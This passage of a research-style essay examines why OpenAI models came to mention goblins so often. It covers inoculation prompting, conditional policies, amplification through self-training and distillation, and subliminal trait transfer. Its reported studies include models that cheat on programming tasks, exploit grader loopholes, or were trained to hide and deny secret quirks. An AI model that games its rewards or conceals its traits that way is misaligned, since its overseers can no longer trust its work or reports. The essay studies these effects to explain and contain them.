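One possible reason is that the published part of the prompt includes an instruction to be playful but no mention of creatures. Suppose the prompt alone produces answers that score 75 for playfulness, with 2 per cent of them mentioning goblins, while the rewarded answers score 80 and 30 per cent of them mention goblins. Training on the rewarded answers would then teach the model to be only slightly more playful but to mention goblins far more often.

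Several fine-tuning results fit this explanation:

- Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that praised users and agreed with their solutions. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise the model later gave, but not its tendency to agree with wrong solutions.
- Tan and colleagues used number lists written by a model that had been told to love owls. Training on the lists raised the share of "owl" answers to questions about a favourite animal from about 10 to 25 per cent. An instruction to love owls during training prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not.
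- When they told models that they were malicious during training on insecure code, the models did not become broadly hostile. They still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

In the last case, a broad instruction kept the broad trait from spreading to other prompts, but not the narrow habit. A prompt that asks for playfulness may likewise keep playfulness from spreading but not goblins. To test this, OpenAI could train the same model with and without a sentence about goblins in the Nerdy prompt, then count mentions of goblins on default prompts. It could also check its existing models, where general playfulness on default prompts should have risen much less than mentions of goblins if this explanation is right.

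### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Another possible reason is that nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the examples set a fixed level for the model to reach. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards the trait as long as answers with it score higher than answers without it. If that reward gap stays constant, the push is strongest when half of the answers contain the trait. A request that raises the share of answers containing the word "goblin" from 2 to 50 per cent therefore makes the initial push about 13 times as strong. The push would be weaker than without the request only if more than 98 per cent of answers contained the word. A request that only partly succeeds could therefore speed up the learning.

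Inoculation has nevertheless had some success in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of Anthropic's production training, where models sometimes learned to cheat on programming tasks. Telling the models that cheating was acceptable substantially reduced its spread into broader bad behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But it also cites Wong and colleagues' finding that inoculation gives only partial protection against cheating itself. A verbal tic is closer to the cheating than to its spread, because the concern is the rewarded habit and not a wider change of character.

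*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating under machine-checked rewards, found a much sharper split. Two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included a sentence pointing to it, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence. Such cheating may be easier to confine to one prompt than a writing tic is, because the sentence pointed directly to the loophole.

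Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while the fine-tuning experiments by Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones. If that holds for style, the broad Nerdy prompt should have kept the goblins from spreading to other contexts better in reinforcement learning than it would have in fine-tuning. But preliminary results by Wichers and colleagues suggest that inoculation may weaken as training gets longer, perhaps because the model starts to interpret the instruction differently.

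To test whether the training method matters, researchers could train one copy of a model by reinforcement learning under the Nerdy prompt and fine-tune another on answers written under the same prompt. They would stop training when both copies mentioned goblins equally often under that prompt, then compare how often each mentioned them by default.

Goblin mentions could also have spread beyond the Nerdy prompt later, if OpenAI reused Nerdy answers as training examples without the prompt. Comparing how often goblins appear in answers to default prompts before and after that reuse would measure its effect. Reuse can't be the whole explanation if the rise in goblin mentions in OpenAI's training samples came before it.

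### Policies that split by prompt

Even without inoculation, reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that depends sharply on the prompt. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes an experiment that used identical questions under two different tags. Training under either tag reduced performance under the other to zero.

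In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the opposite. Each response began with the character's name, and after this stage the model chose each character about half the time.

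They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer B questions, but it almost always responded as Alice, who refuses them. The result held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In a version with six tags and twenty characters, training on three of the tags led the model to respond as the one character who answered all three, and it refused questions with the other tags.

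This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can select a conditional behaviour, but the model had already learned both characters and their link to the tags during fine-tuning. As far as we know, nobody taught OpenAI's models a character who mentions goblins only under the Nerdy prompt.

In this experiment, the ability to answer stayed with the rewarded tag, while the style mostly spread to the other tag. The reward checked only whether the answer was correct, but because correct answers to A questions came from Alice, it also favoured the opening "I am Alice". The model then used that opening on B questions, where it had received no reward. In another version, Alice reasoned in English and Bob in Chinese. Rewarding correct answers to B questions made the model reason in Chinese on those questions and, with occasional exceptions, on A questions too.

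The forum essay *RL creates split personas* argues that conditional behaviour can also arise without such preparation. Suppose some programming tasks reward cheating. Training on them teaches the model that cheating is acceptable both in general and in tasks like these. Other training punishes cheating and cancels the general lesson, but part of the conditional one remains. The model then behaves well in most settings and cheats severely in a few. The essay reports no new experiments and describes its account as "far from being proven", although the cancellation matches what happens to the shared and Sailor-only parameters when default prompts penalise barnacles.

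If the argument is right, it could explain why mentions of goblins spread more easily than cheating. Developers train their models against dishonesty in many settings, but a grader that checks only facts doesn't counteract a general tendency to mention goblins.

### Leaks through similar prompts

Even when a trait stays with its prompt, similar prompts can bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as an inoculation. Models trained on the same answers without inoculation said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The inoculated models almost never did so without the system prompt, but did so nearly 100 per cent of the time with it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the claim at a substantial rate. The results varied greatly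 between training runs, from 0 to 90 per cent under one similar prompt.

The leaks may be smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training examples itself, it later gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about 12 per cent of the time under the training prompt, compared with about 22 per cent when another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it gave no harmful answers under prompts with similar or opposite wording. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

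*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it produces internal activity closer to that produced by the training prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity between the prompts' texts did. It could also explain why goblin mentions grew more under ChatGPT's Quirky and Friendly personalities than under Default, if their prompts produce internal activity closer to that produced by the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI could check this by measuring the model's internal activity under each prompt.

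### Conditions that favour containment

Including ordinary answers to other prompts in the training data can limit a trait's spread, even without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20 per cent that contained fish were poisonous and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

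The table compares the evidence for this and the other conditions.

| Condition | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The training prompt asks for the trait itself | Strong, with several models and traits | Partial protection against cheating, and no direct evidence on verbal tics |
| Training on other prompts shows or rewards answers without the trait | Good for harmful behaviour, but similar prompts cause leaks | Supported by the small multiplication model and by theory |
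| The training prompt has fixed wording | Moderate, and very dependent on the setup | Unclear, and the Nerdy prompt may be a counterexample |
| The model already links the behaviour to the prompt | Mixed, with a clear effect for German and a weaker one for capitals | Strong, but only in models built to have the link |

Asking for the trait in the training prompt has the strongest evidence behind it, but developers can do it only if they know about the trait before training. OpenAI found the link between goblins and the Nerdy reward too late to do this. Developers can train on ordinary answers to default prompts without predicting the trait, as long as the answers come from people or from a model that doesn't already have it.

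## How training on a model's own outputs strengthens a habit

Models write many of the answers in chatbot training sets because their answers cost far less than people's. If a model has a verbal habit, that habit enters the training data. *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning* raised the concern as early as 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, that this could reinforce a model's preferences in words, tone and flow.

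### Four routes back into training

In *rejection sampling*, developers draw many answers from a model, keep the good ones and fine-tune on those. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) used a version called expert iteration. They drew 64 solutions to each school mathematics problem, kept the correct ones, deleted duplicates and fine-tuned the original model on the rest.

Developers can also include a model's answers in its successor's SFT data. If the successor comes from a new pretraining run, this data may be its first exposure to the older model's habits.

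A model can also be trained on preference pairs made from its own outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had versions of Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and grade them. They paired the best answer with the worst and trained the next version on the pairs with DPO. As in reinforcement learning, this training does little or nothing to raise the probability of a word that appears equally often in the best and worst answers.

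Finally, in *distillation*, developers train a student model to imitate a different model, the teacher. The student can copy the teacher's text or, in logit distillation, match the probabilities the teacher gave to each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities.

Distillation passes on a teacher model's style as well as its skills. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found teachers' characteristic grammatical patterns in their students' answers to new prompts. In *Imprinting* (2026), students that learned a task from a teacher also moved towards the teacher's tendency to accept or avoid harm, including in on-policy distillation.

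### Why imitation alone leaves the rate unchanged

Suppose the Sailor company's model mentions barnacles in 0.1 per cent of its default answers. The company trains a successor to imitate 100,000 of these answers, about 100 of which mention barnacles. A successor that imitates them perfectly will also mention barnacles in about 0.1 per cent of its answers. If the company instead continues training the same model on its own answers, the gradients average to zero, so training doesn't push the model in any particular direction.

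This holds only on average. In a set of 1,000 answers, the expected number of barnacle mentions is one, and there is a 37 per cent chance of none. A successor that exactly copied a set with no mentions would never mention barnacles, and neither would any model that learned from it. Sets with at least one mention average about 1.6. So rare expressions tend to disappear while a few become more common by chance, and anyone who studies only the expressions that remain will see growth.

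The loss of rare material is central to *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training on model-written content causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. A goblin in an answer about databases belongs to those tails, so model collapse by itself would make goblins less common.

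Later work made collapse look less inevitable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models that train on a mixture of real data and their own samples. An earlier proof showed that this process is stable if at most a third of the data is synthetic. The paper extends that proof to larger synthetic shares, provided the model can fit the real data closely enough.

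Imitation can also change a habit's rate if the learner has a bias of its own. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats self-training as *iterated learning*, a theory of how languages change when each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. The theory predicts that learners rely on their existing biases when the sample is ambiguous, and that the effect accumulates over generations. Experiments with several language models supported the theory's predictions.

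For example, suppose each new model starts with a bias towards mentioning barnacles, as if it had already seen 100 answers, two of which mentioned them. If it then learns from 1,000 answers with one mention, its rate will be 3 in 1,100, or 0.27 per cent. If it learns from 50,000 answers with 50 mentions, its rate will be only 0.104 per cent. Repeated generations move the rate towards 2 per cent in both cases, but much more slowly with the larger dataset. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) passed 50,000 passages from one generation to the next, and likewise concluded that a sample of that size slows the amplification of biases without eliminating it.

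If self-training made goblins more common, the three most plausible causes are selection, lost prompts and sharpening. Pretraining is probably not the explanation, because there is no obvious reason for a freshly pretrained GPT model to mention goblins unusually often.

### Selection

Suppose developers keep answers with barnacles w times as often as answers without them. Then each round of training multiplies the odds of a barnacle answer by w:

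odds after n rounds = starting odds × wⁿ

With w = 1.5 and a starting rate of 0.1 per cent, the habit grows slowly at first:

| Rounds | Share of answers with barnacles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 77% |

As with a reward, it's enough that barnacles tend to accompany something that the people or programs choosing the answers like.

Ferbach and colleagues derived the rule behind this calculation from a model of people who generate several images and keep their favourite. They assume that the chance of choosing an image is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. If people choose from a very large number of candidates, then

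new probability = old probability × exp(r) / average of exp(r)

When a feature adds a fixed amount to the reward, w is the exponential of that amount. The formula has the same form as the ideal solution to the penalised reinforcement learning objective. Ferbach and colleagues note that t rounds of this selection are equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Five rounds match β = 0.2, which was enough to raise barnacles from 2 to 75 per cent when they earned one extra point of reward.

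Choosing from fewer candidates weakens the effect. A w of 1.5 corresponds to winning 60 per cent of direct comparisons. If people always choose between just two answers, a rare word with this advantage becomes only 1.2 times as common each round. After five rounds, it would rise from 0.1 to about 0.25 per cent. With K candidates, no answer can become more than K times as likely in one round.

The theory assumes that each new model learns the selected data perfectly, so Ferbach and colleagues also tested it on real image generators. They trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and then retrained it ten times on its own output. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes.

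A second version, closer to the goblin case, used the classifier's confidence in its answer as the reward, whatever that answer was. This reward wasn't meant to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. A reward for playfulness could favour goblins in the same indirect way.

*Echo Chamber* gives a clear example of selection acting on the form of a language model's outputs. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text, so they knew exactly which formats the models had seen. One dataset, TinyGSM, contained solutions written as code in a recognisable layout, while another, OpenMathInstruct1, used a different layout. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

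In one model with 150 million parameters, 28 per cent of answers were initially in the TinyGSM format and 62 per cent in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. Within one pass through the training questions, nearly all answers were in the TinyGSM format. The reward did not depend on format, but TinyGSM answers were usually more accurate in models of this size, so selection for accuracy favoured them.

The style that is more accurate early on doesn't always become dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting mix was similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 came to dominate and overall accuracy fell. In models with 1 billion parameters, solutions in ordinary language tended to dominate instead.

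The same study recorded a change that looks much more like a verbal tic. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used both single and double quotation marks around the notes in its code, but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. The choice doesn't affect the answer, so that kind may have accompanied correct answers for some other reason, or become standard by chance.

The best evidence that a stylistic trait can grow over several rounds of self-training comes from answer length. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on human-written examples and examples of grading, and its answers had an average length of 1,092. The average rose to 1,552 after one round of training on its own graded answers and to 2,552 after a second. Over the same two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent. The grading instructions didn't ask for long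 answers, but they gave a point for addressing the question "directly and comprehensively". Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher scores.

They also tried adding only the best answers to the fine-tuning data, which didn't improve the model, whereas training on preference pairs did. Evidently, the same answers can have quite different effects depending on how they are used in training.

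*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found similar growth in a smaller model. After three rounds without a length penalty, the model's answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. But length is easier to amplify than a single word, because every answer has a length that judges can compare. If neither answer in a pair mentions goblins, the comparison neither rewards nor penalizes the word.

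### Lost prompts

A habit can also spread in a single round of training, with no selection, if developers discard the prompt that produced it before training on the outputs, as the Sailor company did when it deleted the system prompt from its records. This is called *context distillation*, and developers often use it deliberately to make a model follow instructions without including them in its prompt.

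Suppose 2.5 per cent of the answers in a training set come from a playful personality that mentions goblins in 7.8 per cent of its answers. The rest come from default prompts, with a rate of 0.1 per cent. These figures roughly match the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT responses and the 78-fold gap, although the 0.1 per cent is invented. With the personality's system prompt removed, the new model can't tell which answers came from which source, so it learns the average:

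0.025 × 7.8% + 0.975 × 0.1% ≈ 0.29%

The default rate has nearly tripled. If the playful personality had supplied 10 per cent of the answers, the new rate would be 0.87 per cent. A 10 per cent share is quite possible, because a training set need not have the same mix of personalities as ChatGPT's traffic.

Unlike selection, this process adds a roughly constant amount to the default rate each round. If the company repeats it with a personality whose own rate stays at 7.8 per cent, the default rate rises by slightly under 0.2 percentage points per round and reaches about 1 per cent after five rounds. It stops rising when the company stops collecting answers from the personality.

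*Asking Back* (2026) provides a good test of the averaging. Researchers planted a conversational habit in a teacher model and used a hidden rule to choose which prompts triggered it. The habit appeared in 17.85 per cent of the teacher's answers. Students that couldn't learn the rule should have shown the habit at about the same rate, and two came close, at 15.5 and 16.0 per cent. But a third showed it at 1.79 times the teacher's rate, or about 32 per cent. The researchers suggest that this reflects the student's small size or something specific to the OLMo model it came from. The teacher's average rate is therefore a reasonable first guess for a student's, but individual students can exceed it considerably.

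Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They instructed a language model to include the word "goblin" in its answers to a wide range of questions. They then replaced that instruction with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and fine-tuned two small models on the resulting examples. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models used the word when answering new questions.

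| Model | Under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |

So the habit spread widely once the instruction that had produced it was gone. When the training prompt described a playful mentor instead, the rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points above the average elsewhere. Keeping a distinctive prompt attached to the examples can therefore confine most of a habit to that prompt, at least in fine-tuning. These models learned from answers that all had the same habit, so their rates are weak evidence of what would happen with a dataset in which only a few answers mention goblins.

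*The Persona Hierarchy Model* also suggests that one round of training can make the next spread further. It proposes that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training on default prompts pulls other characters closer to it. After goblin training with no system prompt, the researchers trained the model to be sycophantic under other prompts. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin stage. If this happens in larger models, training a personality under its own prompt may spread further to other prompts each time developers move some of its habits into the default answers.

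Developers can also avoid this route by leaving the personality's answers out of the training data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that refused requests containing a secret trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' ordinary text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more.

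### Sharpening

When a model generates text, developers can set its *temperature*, T. At a temperature of 1, the model follows its learned probabilities. At other temperatures, each option's probability is proportional to

(learned probability)^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward options that were already likely. A successor model trained on the output will learn these sharper probabilities as its default.

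Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes a model choose its most likely next word more often and unlikely words less often. Suppose a model has written "this bug is a little", and gives "goblin" a 40 per cent chance of coming next and three other words 20 per cent each. At that temperature, the chance of "goblin" rises to 47 per cent. If each new model learns from its predecessor's answers at the same temperature, the chance reaches about 95 per cent after five rounds. But if "goblin" starts at 10 per cent and "glitch" at 90 per cent, "goblin" falls to 4 per cent in the first round.

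The effect on a tic depends on whether the model often reaches the point where "goblin" is the most likely next word. Suppose that only 0.25 per cent of answers take the playful turn that leads to "this bug is a little", so that 0.1 per cent mention goblins. If taking that turn is a single choice between two options, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the share of answers that take it to about 0.02 per cent. Goblin mentions then fall to about 0.009 per cent, even though "goblin" has become more likely after that phrase.

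Yuan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and, at each step, kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. This rule would always exclude the playful turn in this example. Sharpening can therefore turn a common metaphor into a fixed formula, but it will usually remove a tic that depends on unusual wording.

A model that rewards itself can sharpen its own output even at a temperature of 1. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the log-probability it gives that answer. With this reward, the ideal solution raises the probability of each whole answer to the power 1 + 1/β, which at β = 1 means squaring it.

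Distilled models can also vary their behaviour less than their teachers do. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding agent with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model that had supplied its training examples. The student inherited all of its teacher's types of action, but its choices among them had 0.41 bits less entropy, so they were more predictable. If developers had kept only successful examples, that selection could have produced the same result.

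### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In the cases so far, the habit is visible in the training data, so developers could search for it. Cloud and colleagues' 2025 work on *subliminal learning* suggested that searching isn't always enough. Tan and colleagues' owl experiment, in which a model's number lists passed on its favourite animal, is an example of this effect. Cloud and colleagues removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators before they trained the student. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it appeared for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

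*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is much more fragile than it first seemed. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training a small *adapter*, whose output is added to theirs. The adapter's *rank* determines how complex a change it can make. In the open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues updated all the weights.

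The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training under Qwen's usual system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, the best adapter raised this to 50.4 per cent with that prompt, but only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the GPT results have the same explanation.

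Hidden transfer can involve more complicated traits than a favourite animal. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, 2026) used 14 versions of Llama 70B, each with a different secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in political discussions. Other researchers had trained these models to deny their quirks. Prasanna and colleagues distilled each one into an ordinary Llama 70B, using the original's answers to general chat questions, then asked the resulting student models about themselves.

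Under the most direct questioning, the teachers admitted their quirk in about 22 per cent of answers on average, and the students in 65 per cent. The students' figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest rate at any point in training. But when the teacher had no quirk, the students' highest rate was at most 1.5 per cent for 12 of the 14 quirks, so distillation itself rarely produced false admissions.

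One teacher became peppier as a conversation went on. The training data contained only single answers, so it couldn't show this change, but over 80 per cent of the students' answers described the quirk. In another test, Prasanna and colleagues removed every example in which a grader had noticed the teacher's quirk, and the students reported having the quirk about as often as before.

OpenAI's repair included filtering creature words from the training data, which wouldn't be enough if a preference for goblins could pass through answers that never mention them. I wouldn't put much weight on that possibility, because Prasanna and colleagues also trained with LoRA and measured the students' self-reports, not their behavior. The gains were much smaller for Llama 8B students, which have a different base model, so a successor from a new pretraining run may be less susceptible too. A simpler risk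 is that the answers left after filtering are still playful.

### What slows or stops the growth

Fresh human writing is the most general brake. Suppose selection favours barnacle answers with w = 1.5, and each round mixes the selected answers with human text that mentions barnacles 0.1 per cent of the time. The habit then stops growing at a level that depends on the mixture:

| Share of model-written data | Rate at which the habit settles |
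|---|---|
| One third | 0.13% |
| Half | 0.20% |
| 60% | 0.39% |
| Two thirds | 2.6% |
| 80% | 40% |
| All | 100% |

The effect changes sharply when the model's own outputs make up about two thirds (1/w) of the training data. Below that share, human text dilutes the habit faster than selection can build it up. Above it, selection strengthens the habit until it is common.

Ferbach and colleagues saw this kind of stability in their image experiment. When a third of the data was selected output and the rest was real, the average reward still rose, but the ten classes stayed roughly equal. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a case where people come to like what models show them. Whichever option has an early advantage eventually dominates if the training data is all selected output, but with enough outside data the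 system reaches the same equilibrium wherever it starts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found, however, that a limited amount of outside data didn't protect an image generator against people who deliberately chose bad examples.

Adding human text to the training data slows a habit's growth only if people wrote that text. Text collected from the internet now includes answers from earlier chatbots, so it may already contain the words those chatbots overuse.

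An imperfect filter can also stop selection from increasing the habit. If it removes half of the answers with barnacles, w falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the rate falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.024 per cent over five rounds. If w is 1.5 without the filter, removing slightly more than a third of these answers is enough to make the rate fall.

In the goblin experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues also sampled ordinary answers to default prompts from each model before fine-tuning and mixed them into the training data. With these answers included, goblin use under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.0 per cent in Qwen and from 50.5 to 5.4 per cent in Llama, while use under the training prompt rose slightly.

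For preference pairs, developers can remove the advantage when they choose the winners. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) subtracts a penalty for length from each answer's score and adjusts the penalty until winners and losers have the same average length. The same method should work on a word, with the penalty adjusted until the word is equally common in both groups. But developers have to know which word to penalise. A general penalty for repetition would have to compare answers from many conversations, because a goblin metaphor that appears once in an answer is repetitive only if the model has also used it in hundreds of other conversations.

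### How well the steps of OpenAI's loop hold up

Other work provides good evidence for the early steps of OpenAI's proposed loop, in which a rewarded style makes a tic more common in rollouts. *Echo Chamber* shows that rewarding correct answers can make one format dominate, and the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that a reward can favour a feature that nobody meant to reward. Reusing rollouts for training is also common practice.

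The last step, in which fine-tuning on those rollouts strengthens the tic, is the weak one. If the rollouts mention goblins as often as the model already does on default prompts, fine-tuning on them leaves the expected rate unchanged. OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but that is consistent with the loop either amplifying the habit or only preserving it.

Of the three causes of growth, lost prompts seem most likely to explain a visible jump between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Answers written under the Nerdy prompt could have tripled the default rate in one round, even if they were a small share of the data. Selection with w = 1.5 would have raised the rate by only half, though it could have done more if OpenAI chose examples by a score that strongly favoured the Nerdy style. Sharpening would probably have made such a rare word rarer. This comparison depends on how OpenAI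 chose the rollouts and whether it kept their system prompts, and OpenAI has disclosed neither.

As far as we know, nobody has tracked a single word through several generations of language models while controlling what each one was trained on. The closest evidence is that answers grew longer over Yuan and colleagues' two rounds of self-training, but they didn't run a comparison in which the judge ignored length.

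## Other explanations and what each predicts

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward, the spread of its effect through shared weights and possibly the reuse of model-written text. Other processes can also make a word more common, and several may have operated at once. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to explain why ChatGPT overuses 21 words in scientific abstracts. The possible causes they considered included pretraining text, fine-tuning data, the model's architecture, the style of the request and human feedback. They couldn't inspect ChatGPT's training, so they looked for indirect evidence that would favour one cause over another. The same method can be used to compare explanations for the goblins.

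### Early gremlins and the pretraining text

The earliest dated examples of ChatGPT using "gremlin" and "goblin" come from a linguistics blogger's chat history, described in Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026). "Gremlin" first appears there on 23 November 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o. It appears again on 23 March 2025 and is frequent through March and April. "Goblin" first appears on 27 March 2025, in a conversation that no longer loads, so the model is uncertain but was probably also GPT-4o.

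OpenAI introduced the Nerdy personality in August 2025, more than eight months after that first "gremlin", so the personality can't be the original source of the words. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, because a reward can only amplify words that the model already sometimes produces. OpenAI also acknowledged that the habit may have started before it noticed the pattern in November 2025.

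The early sightings show that the model already used the words, but not why their rate later rose. A search of one person's history doesn't give a rate, because it finds the conversations that mention gremlins without counting the rest. Ace Linguist saw the words mainly in casual chats, so a few more casual chats in the spring of 2025 could have produced more mentions of gremlins without any change in the model.

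Internet fashion is a good explanation for where the words came from. Ace Linguist traces "chaos gremlin" and "art goblin" to the blogging site Tumblr, from which such phrases spread to Reddit. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2024 to train on text from both sites. Programmers have an older tradition of such language. A comment on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes an early Unix manual that described "a gnome deep in the system" collecting whatever the user typed.

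Pretraining text could also explain the growth only if newer models were trained on more of this language, or if their training gave it more weight. Ace Linguist noticed that the words became frequent about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, but couldn't find out whether that model had been trained on the Tumblr and Reddit text.

Juzek and Ward tested the pretraining explanation for "delve" and similar words in two ways. They first compared ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts with four large text collections, including Wikipedia and the abstracts of physics and mathematics papers. The words were far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in any of the collections. They then ran two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, and measured per-word entropy, which is higher when text is harder for the model to predict.

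| | Human abstracts | ChatGPT's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 after pretraining only | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 after chat training | 1.051 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's style was slightly harder for the pretrained model to predict than human writing, but much easier for the chat model. This suggests that the preference for the style arises after pretraining. The comparison can't show whether fine-tuning or human feedback caused it, because the chat model had both. ChatGPT's versions also differed from the originals in more than the 21 words.

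Nobody has published a comparison like this for "goblin". If the pretrained models behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mention goblins equally often after the same casual opening, pretraining can't explain the growth between them. OpenAI's training samples are already evidence against pretraining as the main cause, since mentions rose during training.

### Changes in users, settings and hidden instructions

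ChatGPT's goblin count could also rise because people ask for different things, or because the product handles the same requests differently. Both could have happened when GPT-5.1 launched. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the new models followed users' custom instructions more closely, and a change of tone now took effect in ongoing conversations. ChatGPT could also offer to save a preference when a user asked for a certain tone. Someone who had always asked for jokes might get more of them without changing the request.

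Users can also reinforce the habit. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and got a goblin. After the user praised it, goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn of that conversation. The blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* raises the possibility that people also imitate the model's vocabulary in their own messages to it.

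None of this should affect a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts with no saved preferences. OpenAI's training samples probably come close to those conditions, and they showed a rise in goblin mentions. Users would also have to change drastically to make such mentions 40 times as common under one personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The plot from Arena, a service that compares models, shows the same rise, even though Arena's traffic doesn't pass through ChatGPT's personality menu. If the plot comes from blind comparisons, in which people don't know which model will answer, then fans of goblins couldn't have sought out GPT-5.5 either. Arena's message gave no sample sizes, and the topics people bring to the service may have changed between releases, but the plot is still hard to explain by anything specific to ChatGPT's users or settings.

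It also counts against hidden instructions as the cause. Codex gives GPT-5.5 standing instructions more than 3,500 words long, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). Text of that length could unintentionally affect a model's style, and forbidding goblins by name might even make the model more likely to mention them. Wired, which Ace Linguist quotes, speculated that the cause might be an *agentic harness*, software that lets a model carry out tasks and adds a lot of text to the prompt.

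But users also saw gremlins on Arena, where there was no instruction against them. The ban also came after the habit. OpenAI had counted goblins in ChatGPT months before it wrote the ban for GPT-5.5, and it added the ban because employees had noticed the habit in Codex. The same evidence counts against a commenter's suggestion that there was no habit and that a tester just didn't know programmers call unexplained faults gremlins.

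### The LessWrong test

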